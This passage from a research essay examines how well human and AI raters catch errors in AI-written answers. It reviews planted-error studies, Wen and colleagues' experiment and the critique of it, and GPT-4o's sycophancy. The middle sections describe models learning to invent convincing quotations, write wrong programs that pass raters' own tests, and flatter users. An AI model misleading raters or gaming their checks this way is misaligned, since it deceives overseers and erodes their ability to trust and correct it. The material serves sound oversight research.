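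Comparisons with natural errors give mixed results. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, Aurigemma and Panko (2014) had people inspect a simple spreadsheet containing errors its makers had made naturally, and the results were consistent with the earlier experiments. In medicine, *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than the 30% in the BMJ experiment, but gaps in reporting differ from flaws in method. According to *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, studies of past accounting errors have relied mainly on those that auditors detected, so they can't establish what share auditors miss.

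Using inserted bugs to test AI critics or human reviewers of AI-written code requires the same assumption about how those bugs compare with natural ones.

### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Journals and conferences have begun to use AI reviewers, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested such reviewers with planted errors. Fewer studies compare them with people on the same material. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* (2025) describes an early comparison by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 inserted errors, about as well as human reviewers. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can locate errors inserted into papers. It treats the failures of human experts as established and proposes that models point people to passages worth checking.

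Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Adding different models turned up more errors, but rerunning the same model did not. Similarly, a junior and a senior auditor found more errors together than two auditors of the same rank. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

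The figure of 71 depends heavily on how Litvak chose the errors. The models quickly reached the top of the scale on the first set, so Litvak made harder errors, often by deleting text. With the easier errors, the same models would have had a higher detection rate. The result of the BMJ experiment also depends heavily on the choice of errors, and the researchers considered their altered papers much worse than those the journal usually sends out for review.

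Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, controlled difficulty more carefully. They had AI models insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The errors were of four types and had three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. Each altered copy contained at most one error of each type, to keep it closer to an ordinary paper. Twelve AI reviewers then looked for the errors.

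The best system in astrophysics found 71% of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81%. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the errors in astrophysics and GPT-5.5 found 61%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score to 37% but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's. Misrepresented citations in astrophysics were especially hard to catch because the paper itself doesn't contain the information needed to spot them. A system that always fetched and read the cited papers caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%.

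Reviewers can also miss errors because nobody asked them to look for any. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 manuscripts. Two models asked for ordinary reviews detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the work raised this to 22.2%. Giving the models the papers' figures made them find fewer errors and award higher scores. People who review for journals also have to judge whether a paper is interesting and new, so their low detection rates may partly reflect a task broader than finding mistakes.

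A reviewer can raise its detection rate by commenting on more of the paper. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers in one setting and 704 in another, compared with 125 from the system that caught the fewest errors. Litvak did not check how many of these comments were wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unaltered copies and found false-alarm rates below 10% for most systems. That is encouraging, although other AI models did nearly all of the judging. Even if few comments are false alarms, someone acting on GPT-5.5's reviews would have to check about 50 or 70 comments per paper.

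### The precedent for AI raters

Medical reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in their peers' work, and software inspectors working alone missed 60% to 80%. A rater who misses half of an AI model's errors is therefore unremarkable, and a miss rate like that cannot show that AI models have become too capable for their raters to check. To show that, researchers would have to vary the model's capability while keeping the raters, the time allowed and the number of errors similar.

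These results also count against the view that experts can reliably check their colleagues' work. Leike's argument that evaluation is easier than generation relied partly on the fairly consistent decisions of conference reviewers. The BMJ reviewers also reached a sensible overall verdict most of the time, but they missed most of the reasons for it. That may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better, but not for someone who needs a single answer to contain no serious mistake.

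These experiments may overstate how many errors people would catch in AI answers, because the researchers did not watch which planted errors got through and then plant more of those. Human authors do adapt to their reviewers to some extent. Gold and colleagues note that auditors sometimes style their working papers for the person who will review them, and that this affects how many errors the reviewer detects. But an auditor learns from occasional comments by a few colleagues, whereas approval training can use the judgements of many raters to shape every answer a model writes.

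Suppose, using the figures that matched Panko's spreadsheet experiment, that a model makes 50 easy errors, which raters catch 96% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 30% of the time. Raters miss 37 of the 100 errors. Now suppose that training eliminates each type of error at the rate raters catch it, leaving 2 easy errors and 35 hard ones. If correct work replaces the eliminated errors, raters will catch only 34% of the remaining errors, down from 63%, but they will miss 25 errors instead of 37. If hard errors replace them instead, the model will still make 100 errors, and raters will miss 69.

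## Do unaided people miss more errors when the model is stronger?

Researchers often compare the answers of successive AI models but rarely compare how well people judge those answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied both. They gave 32 models five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and came from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. They worded each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", meaning the model refused, evaded the question or wrote something that was not an answer.

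### Non-answers become wrong answers

Early models often produced text that did not address the question, which takes no skill to reject. Newer models got more answers right, but they also gave more wrong answers, because they seldom failed to answer. In the GPT family, non-answers fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family.

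Part of this change came from training models to follow instructions, which usually penalised hedging. Several models in both the LLaMA and BLOOM families have an original and an instruction-trained version, and the instruction-trained versions gave far fewer non-answers and far more wrong answers. But larger original models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, even though none had been trained on instructions or human feedback, so training for human approval can't be the whole explanation.

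More wrong answers mean more work for raters, but the share that raters miss could still stay the same.

### What the survey of raters compared

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues recruited online participants, most of them non-experts, to label models' outputs as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or to say they were unsure. Models made more mistakes on harder questions, but participants did not reject more answers, even though people could recognise which questions were hard.

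If people reject the same share of answers however hard the questions are, that alone can raise their false-approval rate on hard questions. Suppose they reject 30 of every 100 answers. If 20 of the answers to easy questions are wrong, they could catch them all. If 70 of the answers to hard questions are wrong, they must miss at least 40, or 57% of the errors, even if every answer they reject is wrong.

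Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only tasks on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers. Few people can unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. People can't check a claim about the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto this way. This fits the optimists' view that people can judge work they could not produce, but only where the answer is easy to check.

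The article reports the survey results by difficulty, not by model generation, so it can't show whether people missed a larger share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's. It found that newer models gave more wrong answers and that people overlooked many wrong answers to hard questions, but neither finding means that people are worse at judging newer models. The researchers published the participants' responses, so someone could look for such a trend if the records identify the model behind each answer.

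One result also seems to conflict with the claim that obvious errors disappear first. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some very simple ones. But a wrong answer to an easy question can be hard to spot, and in most of the tasks participants accepted too many wrong answers even to easy questions. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do.

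### Guessing in 2026

Newer models don't necessarily guess more. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues calculated essentially the same ratio for the older models and found that it rose with scale.

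In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) reported about 4% on the same test for one of Google's Gemini 4 models. Only one model answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's high rate does not reflect an unusual lack of knowledge. A strong model can also have a low rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) placed Argon level with GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, on the firm's overall index and attributed Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

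At the same false-approval rate, raters miss more errors when a model guesses more often instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly. Of the other 100, one model answers 4 wrong and declines the rest, while the other answers 59 wrong and declines the rest. If raters accept half of each model's wrong answers, a false-approval rate of 50%, they miss 2 errors from the first model and about 30 from the second.

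If a model declines to answer whenever it is unsure, its remaining errors might still be harder for raters to catch, because it would have made them confidently. The figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) don't measure this, because the firm marks answers against an answer key. They also don't show a long-term trend. When the firm updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public and added new ones, so older rates may not be comparable.

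### Harder errors or more lenient checkers?

The best evidence that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot still comes from AI checkers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the survey, found that AI checkers rejected fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in image captions, where AI detectors had more trouble spotting invented details when a stronger model had written the caption.

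Checkers may miss more errors from stronger models because those errors look more like correct work, or because checkers become more willing to accept anything a strong model writes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that checkers also accepted more of the *correct* answers from stronger models, eventually almost all of them, which suggests that leniency played some part.

Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

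d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. These invented raters show how the same false-approval rate can arise in different ways:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
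|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater | 90% | 30% | 1.8 |
| More lenient, equally perceptive | 98% | 60% | 1.8 |
| Equally willing to accept right answers, less perceptive | 90% | 60% | 1.0 |

A rater who knows that a model is nearly always right has good reason to be more lenient. Asked to be stricter, that rater would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. If the rater can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, being stricter just means rejecting more answers, whether or not they are right.

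People who can't judge an answer can also ask the model again and see whether the answer changes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of inconsistency in reasoning models from 2025 by dividing each model's error into bias, which recurs every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks but not on hard ones, where their errors were sometimes less consistent.

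Asking a model the same question again may keep exposing some errors on hard questions even as models improve, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Rewording the question may also help less than it used to, because Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that newer models' results varied less with the wording.

### What specialists can still find

Non-experts recruited online are a poor guide to how specialists would do. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models answer health questions, offers a rare comparison between model generations. Physicians tried to improve on answers written by AI models, and OpenAI scored their versions against criteria that physicians had written for each conversation. The physicians improved on answers from September 2024 models, but not on those from April 2025 models.

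That advantage disappeared in only seven months, but physicians can catch every error in an answer and still fail to improve it. The newer answers may have contained few errors to correct, or physicians may have fixed one problem while cutting something else that earned points. To measure how many errors physicians caught, OpenAI would have had to ask them which statements were wrong.

Business specialists found many faults in leading models' work. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 specialists write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should include. Two specialists then graded every answer from six models without knowing which model had written it. An answer passed if it met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the six, passed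 on 56.9% of the questions, and Mistral Large, the worst, passed on 18.4%. Specialist-written answers to 33 of the questions passed 92.4% of the time.

Those results exaggerate the specialists' lead. The people who wrote the human answers also wrote the checklists for the same questions. They revised each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model missed at least 40% of the checklist. Newer models have also replaced several of the six. Even so, specialists failed the best model on 43% of the questions, so they could still see faults in frontier models' work.

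The checklists probably helped the graders a great deal. Reviewers in the planted-error experiments were especially likely to overlook omissions, and a checklist makes graders check whether specific points are missing. Graders spent about five hours on each set of six answers, which averaged 7,500 words each. That works out to about 150 words a minute, which leaves little time to look anything up, so they could easily have missed a false figure that no checklist item covered.

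### When specialists disagree

Although the specialists' average scores clearly separated the six models, pairs of specialists often ranked the answers to the same question differently. Arnal and colleagues measured their agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 when two people rank everything in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. Agreement was 0.34 for the specialists' stated preferences and 0.43 for rankings based on the checklists. Ignoring ties, two specialists put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time in their stated preferences and 72% in the checklist rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

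This disagreement is not an error rate. One specialist may value a bold plan and another a cautious one, and neither has to be mistaken. If each pair did have a correct order, and each specialist independently found it with probability p, then

τ = (2p − 1)²

which makes p about 79% for preferences and 83% for the checklist rankings. These figures are too high if specialists tend to make the same mistakes, since they then agree while both are wrong. If there is no correct order, p has no meaning.

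Agreement was highest on the checklists, where the questions are the most factual. Judging whether an answer mentions a required step depends less on taste than judging whether its plan is good, so some of the remaining disagreement on the checklists is probably error. Measuring how much would require a third verdict on each item, reached independently of both graders.

METR's researchers face the same problem when they measure models' progress. Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved. For evaluation design, METR's own staff judge the models' work. Newsroom America reports that the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The designs may have improved, or they may only look sounder to the staff who score them. The staff still found none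 of the designs useful, so they were not easily impressed. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

Better tests are possible but expensive. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The results would show how long the tasks take people, but not whether a rater could spot a flawed solution.

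### An experiment that would settle it

A study of raters could cost much less. Researchers would choose questions with independently established answers, collect responses from several generations of models, and give them to comparable raters with the same time limit, without revealing which model wrote each response. They would calculate the false-approval rate only from questions that every model got wrong, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They would also need to show raters correct answers, to keep them from rejecting everything and to check whether they had become more lenient.

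Detecting a rise in the false-approval rate from 30% to 40% would take about 350 judgements of wrong answers per model, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. With an equal number of correct answers, comparing two models would take about 1,400 judgements. The EuroExec graders spent roughly 50 minutes on each answer. At that pace, the comparison would take less than 1,200 hours of work, compared with the more than 4,000 that Arnal and colleagues used.

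Finding enough errors would be harder. If the strongest model answers 90% of the questions correctly, researchers need at least 3,500 questions to collect 350 of its wrong answers, and more if every weaker model must also have answered the same questions wrong. They can find that many questions in fields with answer keys. In strategy or research planning, where people worry most about raters being fooled, specialists would first have to work out the correct verdicts without relying on the kind of quick judgement being tested.

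Successive models also differ in how much approval training they have had. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need weaker and stronger models with the same kind of training, or models trained for correctness alone.

No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions with human raters. Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after approval training, so their experiment tests the effect of that training rather than of greater capability.

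## Does training on human approval make raters accept more wrong answers?

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human approval, and they accepted far more of the wrong answers after the training. In December 2025, three other researchers examined the code and argued that faults in the training had produced much of the effect. They doubted that ordinary approval training would produce a model that misleads people in this way, but they did not challenge the raters' verdicts.

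### Two tasks and three rewards

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Each has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both are far weaker than the models developers train today.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the right answer and the wrong answer people had chosen most often. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people without a time limit had established the right answers. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of coding puzzles, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

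The experiment used three automatic substitutes for the raters. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. Because the programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, Wen and colleagues first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

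That crude reward, based on passing two easy tests, predicted a rater's verdict better than true correctness did, and almost as well as another rater's verdict did. Its correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for true correctness and 0.63 between two raters.

### What the raters did

The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had the passage but only three minutes per question, which was too little time to read all of it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round, including some who accepted whatever argument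 the model gave. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-approval rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False-approval rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Overall error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
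| Overall error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval rate (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The correctness of the answers hardly changed in any of the three comparisons. Raters misjudged more than half of the answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model.

To keep harder questions from inflating the false-approval rate, Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This makes the comparison unusually well controlled on the reading task. Each question had only two options, so both versions of the model gave the same wrong answer and only the argument differed. The comparison is looser on the programming task, because two wrong programs can fail in different ways and to different degrees.

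The samples were small. The researchers' sampling plan implies about 100 such questions in each comparison. If each version's answer received one verdict, each rise has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so the true increase for programming could be from about 5 to 32 points. Training also raised the error rate of 71% of individual raters in the first comparison, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, which covered programming. That 90% was nine people out of ten, and the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

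It seems unlikely that raters accepted more wrong answers because they became lazier. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. They might still have become more lenient rather than less able to see errors.

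The published figures also make it possible to check for leniency. Count false approvals and wrongful rejections per 100 outputs. Their sum is the overall error rate, and their difference is the approval rate minus the share of outputs that are correct. If correctness stays the same, then

change in false approvals = (change in error rate + change in approval rate) / 2

change in wrongful rejections = (change in error rate − change in approval rate) / 2

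| Change per 100 outputs | Reading, task-specific | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approvals | +11 | +8 | +14 |
| Wrongful rejections | +5 | −1 | 0 |

The raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the argument about approval training predicts. If they had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct answers. But wrongful rejections barely fell in one comparison, stayed level in another and rose in the third. A two-point change in correctness would shift each of these figures by only one point.

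Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often marked wrong answers as certainly correct. In the programming task, they gave most of the additional false approvals with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew that hard programs can hide bugs. The pay scheme discouraged raters from choosing "unsure", so these confidence levels are only rough.

### How the answers misled people

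In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. One question asked why a doctor had examined Parks, an alien living among humans, without becoming suspicious. The right answer was that the aliens' anatomy is almost identical to ours. Both versions answered that Parks's disguise was too good, and both made up a quotation from the doctor. The untrained model's quotation ended in nonsense, and the rater rejected it. The trained model wrote a fluent scene in which the doctor pats Parks on the back and declares him healthy, and the rater accepted it as direct evidence from the story.

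The trained model also contradicted itself less. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option at the start and the other at the end, which raters noticed. After training, it usually kept to its wrong answer throughout. It selected real passages that seemed to support that answer, or linked its claims with reasoning that looked sound at first reading.

Training changed the programs differently, leaving the wrong ones with fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easy to follow, and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to rely on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of these tests, while the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one pair, raters found the fault in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but accepted the trained model's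 program, which passed only 26.8%.

In one published example, people queue at a cinema, each holding a single 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. A ticket costs 25 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program must decide whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change. Someone with a 50 needs 25 in change. Someone with a 100 needs 75, which the clerk can make from a 50 and a 25 or from three 25s.

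The trained model's program counts the clerk's 25s but never records the 50s. When someone pays with a 100, it takes away just one 25, then sometimes checks which note the customer two places earlier used, which is irrelevant. Running the published code by hand gives these results:

| Notes in the queue | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 25, 50, 50 | No | No |
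| 25, 25, 50, 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 25, 100 | No | Yes |
| 25, 50, 25, 100 | Yes | No |

The program gives the correct answer for every queue where people pay only with 25- and 50-rouble notes, and for some that include a 100-rouble note. It passed all five of the raters' tests. But it can fail with only two people in the queue, because it lets a clerk who has 25 roubles give 75 in change.

Without running the untrained model's program for the same problem, people saw a fault in it. The program looked back at the previous two customers even when there weren't two. The trained model's program first checks that an earlier customer exists. Training therefore removed a visible sign of careless work but didn't correct the underlying reasoning, which was still wrong.

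Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. Another possible explanation is that a program trained to handle simple inputs will pass simple tests, whoever writes them. Raters accept broken programs in both cases, but if the second explanation is correct, the result is more about weak tests than persuasion, and thorough tests would prevent it.

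### A model trained to be right

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose this time, while the approval rate rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The false-approval rate increased much less than under the imitation rewards. In the programming task, raters also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

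The reading result is harder to interpret. Training did not reward the model for good arguments, so its arguments were poor, and many raters chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. A low false-approval rate may therefore mean only that raters found the arguments unconvincing, including those for right answers. The programming result does not have this problem, and it suggests that the raters' difficulties came from what the model was rewarded for, because further training of the same kind did not cause them when it rewarded correctness.

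### What the model could not see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes problems that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found while trying to build on the experiment. They first reproduced the automatic part of one reading comparison, which used the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

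A possible explanation is that the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories were not enough. With so little text, a model can do little better than guess on most questions, but it can still learn to defend its guesses well.

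The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. They could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. In the toy model of a rater who responds to both quality and appeal, this corresponds to a weight on quality close to zero.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up. They gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering, and labelled each quotation to show whether it matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

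That is strong evidence that the missing text held accuracy down. To isolate its effect, the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They concluded that "reward hacking", which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy, had already disappeared. They did not establish whether the newer model or the new instructions caused the change.

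Chandna and colleagues use a stricter definition than the original claim requires. Wen's team argued that approval had risen without a matching rise in correctness, which can happen even if accuracy doesn't fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at the level of guessing could still be learning to persuade people. Testing this requires human raters, and Chandna's team did not repeat the human part of the study.

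Their main result has the same gap. The model reached 72% accuracy, but nobody measured how many of its wrong answers people would accept, so the false-approval rate could have risen even as the model became much more useful. The labels on quotations also did more than restore the missing text. They exposed invented quotations, which is help that Wen's raters did not have. The rerun shows that approval training can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the relevant information, but it does not show whether people would find the remaining errors harder to spot.

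### The reply

The original team responded in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They wrote that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to study what happens under flawed supervision, and had not instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for misleading a human. They argued that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, especially as their reward models differed a good deal from the people the trained models later misled.

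They also defended the set-up as realistic. They said that popular training software often shortens long texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on whole documents, although the leading laboratories probably can. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. Earlier experiments had also used judges who could not read the full story.

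Chandna and colleagues answered that last point by noting that, in the best-known of those experiments, judges who lacked the story could follow a debate between models and use a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward models in Wen's experiment had neither. Chandna and colleagues also objected that Wen's paper never mentioned these limits. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists what the reward models received, and the list does not include the story. But the table also omits the story from what the trained model received, although that model saw part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

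The reply is more convincing that the misleading answers were unintended than that the experiment was realistic. Nobody asked for misleading answers, so "unintended" is fair. However, the paper presented its method as a standard form of RLHF, and a developer who found that most training questions were unanswerable would normally fix them. Companies with small budgets may well make such mistakes, but then the experiment illustrates a hazard of poor training, which is a narrower claim than the one readers took from the paper.

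### What survives in each task

The human measurements for the reading task remain valid. They show that a model rewarded by a judge with no access to the source can learn to mislead people who have the source but little time to use it. They no longer show what ordinary approval training does. The judge's position is close to that of the raters in the theorem by Lang and colleagues, who see only part of what happened, so training on their verdicts favours whatever looks best to them. Real raters are often in that position, for example when an answer cites a document they can't open or have no time to read. The size of the effect is a poor guide to other cases, because the model could seldom work out the right answer in this task and had little to improve except persuasion.

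Even so, Wen's team found that correctness rose when they rewarded it directly. If that control used the same shortened stories, the missing text limited what the model could learn, but the model must still have learned something about which answers were right, either from the minority of answerable questions or from clues in the wording of the options.

The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the model to write dense code that people find hard to read. But the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the programming experiment.

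The control, a model trained on correctness, strengthens that view. Shortened descriptions and a cap on length probably applied to it too. If those limits made programs misleading, its programs should also have been misleading, but raters had much less trouble with them. The difference therefore probably comes from rewarding a model for programs that pass two easy tests instead of all the tests.

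The result is still modest because it comes from one small model, ten raters and a reward that the researchers wrote by hand. A developer with a thorough set of tests would use it, and the control suggests that false approvals would then rise much less. The finding applies best to ordinary software, where the available tests cover only some of what a program must do and a reviewer runs a few more tests before approving it.

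### Looking for a replication

No later study appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment, either with the corrected set-up or with a newer model. Cost doesn't convincingly explain this, because a large AI company could easily afford the work, though it strained an academic budget. The original took 150 hours of human work, and each of the critics' training runs needed eight graphics processors for about three days. Fluri has since co-written a broader appeal for better evidence, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many studies of misaligned AI are not yet strong enough to support critical decisions about safety.

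The closest later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured the answers rather than people's ability to judge them. It compared models before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating of 5, which the paper describes as a 48% increase, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common. On political questions, weasel words increased by about 10%, empty rhetoric by about 6%, and the other two by about 4% each.

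These results support part of the original claim, since approval and misleading language rose together under a different set-up. But an answer full of weasel words may be correct, and a reader may notice the vagueness and discount it. To connect the results to the false-approval rate, researchers would have to ask people which answers were wrong.

### When the raters are users

Hired raters and users approve of answers for different reasons. Wen's raters had a passage or a program to check and earned more for correct judgments. A chatbot user who presses the thumbs-up button has no such task and may be rewarding a correct answer, a friendly tone or support for something they already believe. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users'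 reactions. They doubt only that Wen's experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from hired raters.

The clearest commercial case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night in response to its behaviour, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

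OpenAI later said that each of the update's changes, including the reward for users' clicks, had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

The expert testers who felt that something was off had not identified it as sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not cover sycophancy, so managers had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against the favourable ratings. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

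Wen's team had warned that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled like anyone else. At OpenAI, the spot checks worked better than the ratings. People could see the problem at least dimly, and they recognised it within days once the model was in wide use. The approval counts did not reveal it, and OpenAI was wrong to trust them. The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a model worse in ways that don't show up in the approval figures. It is much weaker evidence about errors of fact, because nobody measured how many false statements users accepted from either version.

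A mild preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this mathematically. Let q be the share of answers in which the starting model endorses the user's belief. When training is gentle, the ideal result of training changes that share by approximately

q(1 − q) × (average score when agreeing − average score when not agreeing) / β

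Here β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Agreement increases whenever agreeing answers score even slightly higher on average.

Stronger training makes the effect much larger. Say the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of half a point in the reward model's scores. If answers differ in no other way that affects their scores, the ideal result of training gives:

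| Strength of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistaken user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can thus produce a model that agrees almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common. This suits a bias that developers already know about and can measure, as OpenAI now can with flattery. It is harder to apply to invented quotations or broken programs, because developers have to recognise them before penalising them.

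## How do time, length and rare errors limit what raters catch?

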